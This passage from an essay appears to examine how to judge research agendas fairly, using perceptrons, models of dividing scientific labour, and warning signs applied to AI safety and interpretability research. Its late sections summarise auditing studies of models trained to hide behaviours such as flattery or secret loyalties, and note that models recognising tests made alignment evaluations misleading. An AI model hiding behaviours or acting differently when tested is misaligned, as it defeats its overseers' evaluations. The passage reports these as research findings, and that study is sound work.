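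Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger in the essay *Hindsight bias*. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the rubber seals that failed in 1986. But to prevent the disaster without hindsight, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals. Likewise, a funder who dropped every research agenda with a serious critic would have few left to fund.

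### The case of neural networks

For a long time, a list of bad framings would probably have included neural networks. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify patterns. The most basic version multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out the perceptron's limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

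A small example shows the kind of limit they had in mind. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "yes" only if exactly one of them is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a threshold *t*, it needs

*w*₁ > *t*, *w*₂ > *t*, 0 ≤ *t* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

The first two conditions give *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum also exceeds *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, so training can't help. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results, for example about telling whether a figure is in one piece.

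An extra layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs "yes" if the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending their analysis to such networks would be "sterile", but said it was important to settle whether that was true. Papert later wrote that they were partly motivated by the money and effort they thought people were wasting on such machines, so they were in effect arguing that neural networks were misdirecting research.

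Funding for neural networks in the United States dwindled, and few people worked on them in the 1970s. After the field revived in the 1980s, many people blamed Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* for the decline. Minsky and Papert rejected that explanation in their 1988 edition, saying that progress had already almost stopped for lack of theory. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, argued in 1996 that the book's proofs had not settled the matter by themselves. Several groups had already moved to other work during the 1960s. In his account, people came to treat the proofs as decisive because the rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols, had by then won most of the money and authority.

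The dates suggest that *Perceptrons* wasn't the only reason funding for neural networks fell, but the book may still have contributed. Minsky and Papert's views were well known before it was published in 1969, and it gave funders a respectable reason not to resume their support. Nobody can say how much money neural networks would have received without it.

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to train neural networks with several layers. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and the approach soon became dominant in the field.

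Concluding that the funders of 1970 were wrong could also be outcome bias. Computers were far too slow for the networks that succeeded in 2012, and large collections of labelled pictures didn't exist, so a huge programme in the 1970s might have achieved very little. A small one is easier to defend, because the mathematics behind backpropagation was available by 1970 and Paul Werbos proposed using it to train neural networks in 1974. The critics' grounds for cutting the work back were good, and much stronger than their grounds for almost ending it.

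The revival of neural networks also doesn't show that other unpopular agendas are sound. Neural networks are famous because they were revived, and we rarely hear about the agendas that critics were right to end.

### Three questions for a fair test

A fair judgement of an agenda should rely on evidence that the outcome can't distort. Three questions help with this.

The best evidence of what was known at the time is a document written before the outcome, since people's memories of their own predictions shift. When Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to recall their forecasts about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Open Philanthropy's written doubts about MIRI in 2016 are therefore more useful than anyone's later recollections.

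Judging a failed agenda fairly means asking what alternatives were open at the time, because a rival's later success doesn't show that it looked better then. Minsky and Papert had a serious alternative in programs that manipulated symbols, which were producing more impressive demonstrations. Researchers working on defenses for image classifiers could have studied more limited attackers, as some colleagues did.

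One test of an agenda's researchers is how quickly they left once evidence against it came in. Each further year is a new decision made with more information, so a reasonable start can't excuse ten more years. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did well by this standard when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, whereas researchers working on image defences kept repeating known testing mistakes after 2018.

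A field's response to a failing agenda should be judged by whether effort shrank roughly in line with the evidence and whether somebody kept working on the part the evidence didn't cover, not by speed alone. In 1969, that part was how to train neural networks with several layers. Most people left neural networks quickly, and the few who stayed kept the field alive.

### When hindsight bias becomes an excuse

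Defenders of a failed agenda can misuse the idea of hindsight bias to dismiss every criticism, and some will sincerely believe what they say. Psychologists have found that people tend to call a failure unforeseeable when they had control over it, whereas bystanders tend to say they saw it coming. Testimony from inside and outside a field may therefore be biased in opposite directions.

An objection published before the outcome was known can't be dismissed as hindsight. Disentanglement researchers, for example, had access to a closely related impossibility result published in 1999. But almost every agenda has critics, and some of them will be right by luck, so an early objection counts for more if it identified the particular flaw that later mattered and the people who received it had no good answer.

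It also matters how hard a warning was to check. Yudkowsky's argument about Challenger depends on how much it would have taken to act on every warning that seemed equally serious, but some warnings in machine learning take little work to investigate. Researchers who proposed image defences, for example, could have attacked their own models more thoroughly with existing techniques. Failing to do so was a mistake whatever the result would have been. Researchers whose methods happened to work may have made the same mistake, but nobody looks for it in those cases.

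## Why early influence both helps and harms a field

A field can fail because its people work on so many different things that nobody gets far with any of them. A shared framing protects against this by drawing people to the same problems, but it can also draw in far more people than it deserves, which is what critics of a failed agenda usually complain about. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of this trade-off. These models can't settle whether any real agenda was a mistake, but they help identify which features of a field matter.

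### When some people should back the weaker approach

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so every chemist uses them, but only model-building would have worked.

Suppose the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

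*p*(*n*) = *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance with unlimited workers and *k* is how quickly extra effort pays off. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method will succeed, so we can add their chances. Take ten chemists, with *k* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models:

| People on X-rays | People on models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 47.5% |
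| 7 | 3 | 61.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 62.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.1% |

The tenth person on X-rays adds less than one percentage point, while the first person on models adds almost eight. The group therefore does best when four people work on models, even though all ten consider that method worse.

Kitcher points out that ambition can produce nearly the same result. Suppose the discovery wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. If all ten chemists use X-rays, each has a 4.8% chance of winning. A chemist who switches to building models has a 7.8% chance. Chemists keep switching until three are building models, which is almost the best division.

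This works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people before it gets anywhere. In Kitcher's other version, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. If a method needs *m* people to reach its full potential, the chance for smaller groups is

*p*(*n*) = *p*(3(*n*/*m*)² − 2(*n*/*m*)³).

If *m* is 30 and the values of *p* stay the same, a field of 20 people should now put everyone on X-rays, which gives a 37% chance of success, compared with 21% for an even split. But a field of 100 should put at least 30 people on each method, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%.

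The larger field may never divide its researchers between methods. If all 100 people use X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize, and anyone who switches alone has only a 0.1% chance, so nobody wants to go first. If a laboratory of seven switched together, each member's chance would rise to about 0.6%, and others would then gain by following. Kitcher concludes that a little autocracy in laboratories can make a field more flexible. Google DeepMind's interpretability team switched as a group in this way when it gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal.

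So researchers in a young field can be right to concentrate on one framing and wrong to keep doing so after the field has grown, even if no one made a foolish choice. The numbers are invented, and real researchers don't know their chances of success. Kitcher replies that a rough sense of which methods are overcrowded would be enough. That is reasonable for two methods that everyone has heard of, but a framing can also keep people from noticing that another method exists.

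### Sharing results too well

Researchers also influence one another through their results. Zollman gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. At the start, they give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two try the new one. Each of those two gets a slightly disappointing result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

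If everyone hears about both results, the most optimistic researcher's estimate becomes

(0.66 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.66 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.46.

The other three researchers' estimates are even lower, so all four go back to the old treatment. They already understand it well, and they learn nothing about the new one by using it, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only their own result, their estimate would have been about 56%, and they would have tried the new treatment again.

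Zollman then simulated larger groups. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and each heard only from two neighbours, while in another, everyone heard from everyone. The fully connected groups settled much faster, but more often on the worse option. With ten researchers, the chance of ending up with the better option was about 89% when everyone shared and 97% in a ring. Unlucky results in a ring mislead only a few people at a time, so somebody usually keeps testing the better option long enough to show that it works.

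*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that Zollman's result depends heavily on the settings. In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. Rosenstock and colleagues tested many other settings, running at least 10,000 simulations for each. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

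A ring also helped larger groups less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12% of the time and the ring found it every time. But the connected group took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. Limiting communication therefore helps only when a small group has little data and the options are hard to tell apart, and otherwise it mostly slows the group down.

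Even in those difficult cases, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than keeping researchers ignorant. A field can require more data before it drops an option, or keep a few stubborn people who go on testing the unpopular one. This seems right to me as a reading of the model, because the ring helps by keeping the experiment going.

Early alignment theory resembles the difficult cases in Zollman's model, since it had few researchers and its approaches were hard to rank. But researchers in the model can test whichever option they choose, while the theorists had no advanced AI to test anything on. Research on image defences was a much larger field with plenty of data, so a few unlucky early results probably don't explain why people stayed with it.

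Newcomers often see which agenda others have joined without seeing their evidence, and that can mislead them too. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people say "red" and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so the first and fourth draws together contain at least as many red marbles as blue. The other two announcements add a little more evidence for red, so the fourth person says "red", and so does everyone afterwards, even if the bag is mostly blue.

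In laboratory versions of this game, groups waste much of their information. Some people trust their own draw over earlier players' choices, which gives later players something new to learn from. Like a player who copies earlier choices, a researcher who joins a popular agenda because clever people chose it may add to its reputation without adding any evidence.

### Large fields and their famous papers

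Citations give some evidence of how this works in real fields. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, which a database sorts into 241 subjects. For each subject and year, it compared the number of new papers with what those papers cited and how they later fared.

| Papers published in the subject that year | Share of new papers that "disrupt" earlier work |
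|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

The ranking of the 50 most cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to its top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

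Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read turn to papers they already know, and that new ideas arriving all at once crowd one another out. Experienced researchers also cited the famous papers more as their field grew, so newcomers' habits can't fully explain the increase.

However, causation could run the other way. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a young field may explore until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, and then grow because of them. Field size still mattered after they adjusted for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule this explanation out.

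A stable list of famous papers also doesn't prove that a field has stopped progressing. The most cited article in molecular biology, which describes a way of measuring protein, has ranked first every year since 1982, though the field has clearly advanced since then. The 241 subjects are as broad as oncology, so a specialty could change its framing completely without much effect on these figures. The study is decent evidence that attention becomes harder to shift as a field grows, but weaker evidence that this harms the field.

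A small early lead may also matter. *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution* (Yun, Kim and Jeong, 2015) tracked scientific concepts in English texts from 1800 to 2008. Concepts that barely passed a certain level of early adoption could last much longer than those that barely missed it. In the paper's model, widely adopted concepts that spread slowly tended to have more inherent strength than those that spread quickly.

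### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A more direct way to study influence is to see what happens when it suddenly ends. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. They used software to group papers by keywords, titles and abstracts into 3,076 small subfields around each scientist's recent work.

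Azoulay and colleagues matched these with 31,142 subfields around similar scientists who were still alive. The matched papers came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the scientists were about the same age. They compared how publication changed in the two groups after each death. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the later difference.

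Papers by the dead scientists' former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase was about 38% for papers that ended up among the most cited 1% in their year. Most of the additional papers came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and often didn't cite the dead scientist.

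Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, rather than blocked by one. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 scientists sat on a funding panel of the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited a journal. The increase was also concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially prominent scientist. Surviving co-authors may have been able to keep newcomers out, however, since the increase tended to be smaller where those co-authors had more influence over funding and journals.

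These findings don't show that science would be better off without its leaders. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so their new papers at least partly replaced work they would have done on other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that an influential leader may help a field at its start, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's work. They couldn't test this with their data, because the scientists they studied were already established.

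Azoulay and colleagues also advise against applying the results to fields that are organised differently. AI safety is much younger and smaller than biomedicine, and a handful of companies and foundations fund much of the work. They expect fields to change more easily when people work alone or in small groups, and insiders to keep control when research needs expensive equipment. AI safety includes both kinds of work, since anyone with the right training can write a paper on agent foundations but only a few organisations can train a leading model. I therefore expect the same reluctance to challenge famous people, but we can't use the 8.6% to estimate how strong it is.

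### Progressive and degenerating programmes

If influence can keep people in an agenda after it stops being useful, they need a way to tell when that has happened. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed one around 1970. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a belt of smaller assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Adjusting them is normal. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known failures.

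Newton's theory of gravity helped astronomers find Neptune, but it also led them to look for a planet that doesn't exist. When Uranus strayed from the path the theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. The two proposals looked equally reasonable when astronomers made them, and only by searching for the planets could they tell which was right.

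In machine learning, a result on a test that didn't exist when researchers designed their method can count as a new fact. By this standard, adversarial training was progressive, because it held up against later, stronger attacks. Many other image defences fixed a weakness that an earlier attack had exposed, then failed against the next attack designed to break them.

Paul Feyerabend pressed the standard objection that Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. Such a programme can recover, so its members can always ask for a few more years. Lakatos accepted that someone may reasonably stay with one, provided they are honest about its record. Neural network research would have looked degenerating to most observers in the 1970s, but the few people who stayed with it were right.

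The objection is serious for an individual deciding whether to leave a research programme, but less so for a field. A field has to decide how many people should stay, and on Kitcher's model it can be right for a few to stay for a long time. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a small minority, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. A degenerating record is a good reason to stop sending most of a field's newcomers and money to a programme, but it does little to justify closing the programme.

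### Why good features make bad framings last

The distance limit on changes to images shows how a framing's advantages can turn into obstacles. Because the limit was precise, reviewers could check a number without agreeing on what robustness was for. It was also easy to adopt, since a student could download the images and a standard attack and have a result within months. A field without these advantages might never have attracted enough researchers to sustain itself.

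But anyone who proposed a better definition of a small change had no earlier results to beat and few reviewers who knew how to judge the work. Each paper that used the old definition made it a little harder to abandon, whether or not the definition was any good. Concentrating research on a few datasets creates the same difficulty, and so does the selection Wentworth describes, in which people who get visible results stay and the others leave.

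The same precision helped re-tests expose the broken defences. But the re-tests did much less to get people to work on a different question, because a broken defence left the old problem unsolved and people could try again.

Agent foundations, by contrast, was hard to enter and had no score to improve, so it tied up few researchers directly. But nobody could check its progress by repeating a test.

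## Early warning signs that an agenda is misdirecting effort

Researchers and funders have to decide whether to stay with an agenda before they know how it will turn out. A warning sign helps them only if somebody can check it at that point. The cases examined so far suggest six signs of this kind:

| Sign | How to check it at the time |
|---|---|
| No failure condition | Ask the researchers to name a result that would make them stop. The sign is present if they can't, or if that result arrives and they carry on without a new reason. |
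| Stalled outside task | Choose a task outside the agenda that success should help with. The sign is present if the agenda's own measure has improved for two years and results on the task haven't. |
| Strong simple baseline | Give a simple method the same data and the same tuning. The sign is present if it does as well. |
| Unused results | Ask the people who build the systems which results they use, and read their documents. The sign is present if they use none. |
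| Size-driven scores | Run a safety benchmark on several sizes of one model family with the same safety training. The sign is present if size explains most of the differences. |
| Failed re-tests | Have outsiders test the published methods. The sign is present if most methods lose most of their advantage. |

The thresholds of "two years" and "most" are arbitrary, but someone has to set them in advance, or people working on the agenda will find reasons to change them.

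### Two early warnings

Bryant Walker Smith warned about trolley cases in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* in January 2015, 17 months before the Moral Machine website opened. The question journalists, regulators and academics had most often asked Smith, a legal scholar, was whom a car should kill. A working group he belonged to had briefly listed the trolley problem among the biggest barriers to fully automated cars. Smith thought such dilemmas were "overhyped" and that the basic ethical question was how safe these cars had to be before companies could sell them.

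Part of Smith's argument was easy to check. Automatic emergency brakes were already on sale and saving lives, even though they act just before a crash and could in principle face a dilemma. Manufacturers evidently hadn't needed to solve it before selling them. Smith also pointed out that these systems sometimes detected objects that weren't there and missed others that were. Worry about such false alarms later led Uber to program a delay into its test cars' emergency braking.

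Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start the field, published their warning about image defences in July 2018. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers can design a picture from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

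Well over fifty recent papers had used the distance limit, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used it to secure a real system.

The distance limit was a reasonable place to start, because a classifier that fails against a restricted attacker will also fail against one with more freedom. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness within the limit as necessary but not sufficient. But according to the same paper, the vast majority of research stayed within the limit, and the reason for starting there doesn't justify that.

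### The signs in the known cases

The table lists the first clear report of each sign among the sources discussed so far. Someone may have noticed a sign earlier without publishing it.

| Case | Sign | Date | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley cases for self-driving cars | Unused results | January 2015 | Bryant Walker Smith |
| Early alignment theory | No failure condition, in part | 2016 | Open Philanthropy |
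| Small changes to images | Failed re-tests | 2017 | Carlini and Wagner |
| Small changes to images | Unused results | July 2018 | Gilmer and colleagues |
| Disentanglement | Stalled outside task | 2018 | Locatello and colleagues |
| Neural recommenders | Strong simple baseline | 2019 | Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues |
| Metric learning | Strong simple baseline | 2020 | Musgrave and colleagues |
| Safety benchmarks | Size-driven scores, in part | 2024 | Ren and colleagues |
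| Sparse autoencoders | Strong simple baseline | March 2025 | Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | None | | |

Two entries only partly fit these warning signs. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, which is a weaker criticism than saying no result could count against it. Ren and colleagues compared models that differed in more than size, so their correlations can't separate the effect of size from that of better safety training.

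These dates show when somebody first ran each check and published the result. Most of the checks could have been run earlier, in several cases years earlier. For example, the developers of neural recommenders could have tuned a simple method properly before submitting their papers. Only the warnings about trolley cases and alignment theory came before most of the attention those subjects received.

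RLHF shows none of these signs because it worked and companies were eager to use it. The signs help identify research that fails or that nobody uses, so a funder relying on them would miss successful research whose benefits go mainly to another purpose. To catch such research, the funder would have to ask who else wants the result and how soon they would get it without the funding.

The signs fit the other cases well, but this is weak evidence for them because they came from those cases. A fairer test is how often they appear in agendas that succeeded.

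### False alarms

Anyone who treated unused results as a warning sign would have wrongly flagged RLHF between 2017 and 2020, when it had little commercial value. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT in 2022.

In 2022, process supervision would have failed a comparison with a simple baseline, because models trained with it got almost as many answers wrong as models trained with feedback on final answers. A funder who dropped it then would have missed the clear advantage that OpenAI found a year later.

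Work in 2020 on how models behave when they recognise a test would have looked even worse, because it would have had no real behaviour to study and no product team to help. Google DeepMind notes that researchers had theorised about this behaviour for many years but had seen only minor examples before 2025. That year, the problem made Anthropic's alignment tests misleading.

The re-tests of image defences gave good reason to doubt the whole field, but that doubt was misplaced for adversarial training, which held up. People can also overreact to sound criticism, as American funders may have done with Minsky and Papert's proofs about simple neural networks.

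These examples show that false alarms happen, but not how often. Measuring the rate would require listing agendas and recording their warning signs before the results were known.

### How much a sign should change a funder's mind

Without such a list, an invented example can at least show what the rates would imply. Suppose that 30% of agendas misdirect effort, and that a sign appears in 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Out of 100 agendas, 24 are misdirecting and show the sign, while 28 are sound and show it anyway. The chance that a flagged agenda is misdirecting is therefore

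24 / (24 + 28) ≈ 46%.

The sign raises the probability that an agenda is misdirecting effort from 30% to 46%, so a funder who closed every flagged agenda would close slightly more good agendas than bad ones. The absence of the sign is more informative, since only 6 of the 48 unflagged agendas (12.5%) are misdirecting effort.

A second sign with the same rates would raise the probability to 63% if it appeared independently of the first. But signs often have a common cause. An agenda that doesn't help with any outside task will probably have no users either, so finding both signs is only slightly stronger evidence than finding one.

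Testing a flagged agenda with a small, inexpensive experiment is better than closing it. Suppose that 90% of misdirecting agendas would fail the experiment, compared with 20% of sound ones. Of the 52 flagged agendas, about 22 misdirecting ones and 6 sound ones would fail. An agenda that failed would then have a 79% chance of being misdirecting, which is high enough to justify moving some of its funding elsewhere.

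### Safeguards and their costs

**Stopping conditions.** Researchers can quickly write down what would make them stop, but they can also choose a condition they will never meet. One experiment is usually too little evidence to justify stopping, because so much can go wrong in it. A condition based on several tests, with a set number that must fail, would be fairer and harder to evade. Someone outside the project should agree to it.

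**Time limits.** Google DeepMind recommends setting a time limit before an exploration starts and reviewing the work at the end, ideally with someone outside the project. A team that wants to continue without a proxy task should set a second limit and not extend again. Throughout, researchers should stop every few days to ask what they have found. The main drawback is that good ideas may need longer than the two weeks the team aims for.

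**Proxy tasks** give quick feedback, but a method can succeed at one for reasons that don't apply to the real goal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success is informative only if the evidence rules out explanations under which the method would solve the proxy task but fail at the goal. Its example is sparse autoencoder probes that did worse on unfamiliar data because the training data hadn't determined which features should carry over. Testing on several kinds of data can guard against this, but it makes the task slower and more expensive.

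**Independent adaptive evaluation** is quick for image defences. Carlini says in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he can tell within two days whether a defence works, but he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. Rando and colleagues describe some of the difficulties. Companies update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be testing a different system. Researchers also often use an AI judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many harmful ones.

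One warning sign that reviewers can check for without running any experiments is a defence that seems to do better against a stronger attacker, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion". For example, making a model call a cat anything but a cat should be easier than making it call the cat a dog. If a paper reports that the first attack succeeds less often, its attacks were probably too weak.

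To report how strongly scores on a new safety benchmark correlate with general capabilities, its creators would have to run it on a few dozen models. That is affordable for multiple-choice questions but expensive for long agent tasks. A high correlation is not enough reason for funders to reject a benchmark, because an accurate safety test can have one.

A correlation also can't show which dangers a benchmark leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known, predefined risks. Only 34% stated which risks they didn't cover, though doing so takes just a paragraph.

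Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often users make that kind of request. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests involving hate. After the adjustment, about 1 self-harm failure and 7 hate failures are expected in every 100,000 queries. This assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, which may be far from true.

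A funder could reserve, say, a tenth of its budget for people who reject the main framing. The best argument for this comes from models like Kitcher's, in which the first few people on a neglected method add more than the last few on a popular one. The funder would have to accept that much of this money will go to ideas that fail. It would also need reviewers from outside the main agenda, since insiders might count a small variation on their own work as a rival framing.

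### Would strict tests kill slow research?

These safeguards favour work that produces something soon, but the most important discoveries may come from research whose use nobody could have predicted. Google DeepMind concedes that this might be true, and its team members disagree about how much undirected research to do.

One of its examples supports the objection. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic supervised a project that began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal. They then found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent the character, which led to practical tasks such as making the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started from a proxy task. It adds that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement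 and early access to new models, so most researchers shouldn't expect the same success.

A time limit needn't end the work. Researchers can treat it as a date to decide whether to continue or try another approach to the same problem. Google DeepMind also allows longer periods for research with slow experiments, such as designing new kinds of network. In its view, knowing which ideas are great is harder than persevering with them.

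This is a good answer for people who can run experiments, but it is less help to those with theories about machines that don't exist yet, who may have nothing to test for ten years. For such work, larger agendas should face stricter tests. A handful of theorists cost little if they turn out to be wrong, so funders can support them without asking for early results. An agenda that needs hundreds of people should have to pass several tests first. Under this rule, agent foundations could have kept its three to six researchers, while researchers on image defences would have had to answer Gilmer and colleagues before the field grew any further.

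### Task-driven interpretability in 2026

Task-driven interpretability is young enough for these warning signs to be useful in practice. Google DeepMind's team adopted it over the year to December 2025. One of its main proxy tasks is the auditing game, in which some researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and others try to discover it. Several groups have since measured whether tools that read a model's internal activity help to discover the behaviour.

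In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With only conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which gave the model many unfinished texts to complete and did not use its internals. The tools that used the internals were less effective, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

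In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. When a model explained its rule honestly, asking it worked at least as well as any method that used its internals. When it gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

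*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the model Gemma 3 was wrong about what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. An AI predictor had to judge whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools that read the model's internal activity than with the conversation alone, although all three had helped in auditing games.

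Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to find because it adds concepts to the model's activity that are unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt.

Two of the signs are present, at least for tools that read internal activity. Simple methods often do as well or better, and success in auditing games hasn't carried over to natural behaviour. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how models use software tools, plain probes predicted a model's decisions better than autoencoder features did on every reported measure, though the researchers still preferred the features because people can inspect them.

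The auditing games may also be unrealistic because the test models sometimes mention their planted biases in their written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a test model did this and how often investigators without access to its internals found the bias. Simple methods may therefore look better in these games than they would against a model that didn't mention its bias.

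Even the claim that these tools suggest unexpected explanations now looks weaker. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which one tool had revealed the cause of some odd behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone, though four cases are too few to settle whether the claim is wrong.

Other signs are absent. Developers use this research; Anthropic, for example, included interpretability results in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, though with many reservations. The main studies compare investigators with and without each tool, so a more capable investigator alone can't make a tool look useful. All four researchers behind the test on natural behaviour had helped build at least one of the tools that failed it, which suggests that people in this agenda are willing to publish negative results about their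 own work.

Failure is harder to define for the agenda as a whole, because researchers may use any method, including plain prompting, and can drop a tool that fails and carry on. That is sensible for them but awkward for a funder paying specifically for work on models' internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advises such funders to estimate how much safety a large investment would add compared with other uses of the same money. A funder could also set a condition now, for example that by the end of 2027 some tool that reads internal activity must predict natural behaviour better than is possible from the conversation alone.

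Failing that condition would not be conclusive. Karvonen and colleagues could test only behaviour that a change to the prompt would explain, but safety teams most need these tools when no such change is available, such as when a model suspects it is being tested but does not mention it. The researchers also excluded methods that alter a model's internal activity, such as the steering that helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

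The signs are not a reason to return to complete reverse engineering either. Zhong and colleagues also got no reliable benefit from circuit tracing, which tries to follow a model's calculations step by step.
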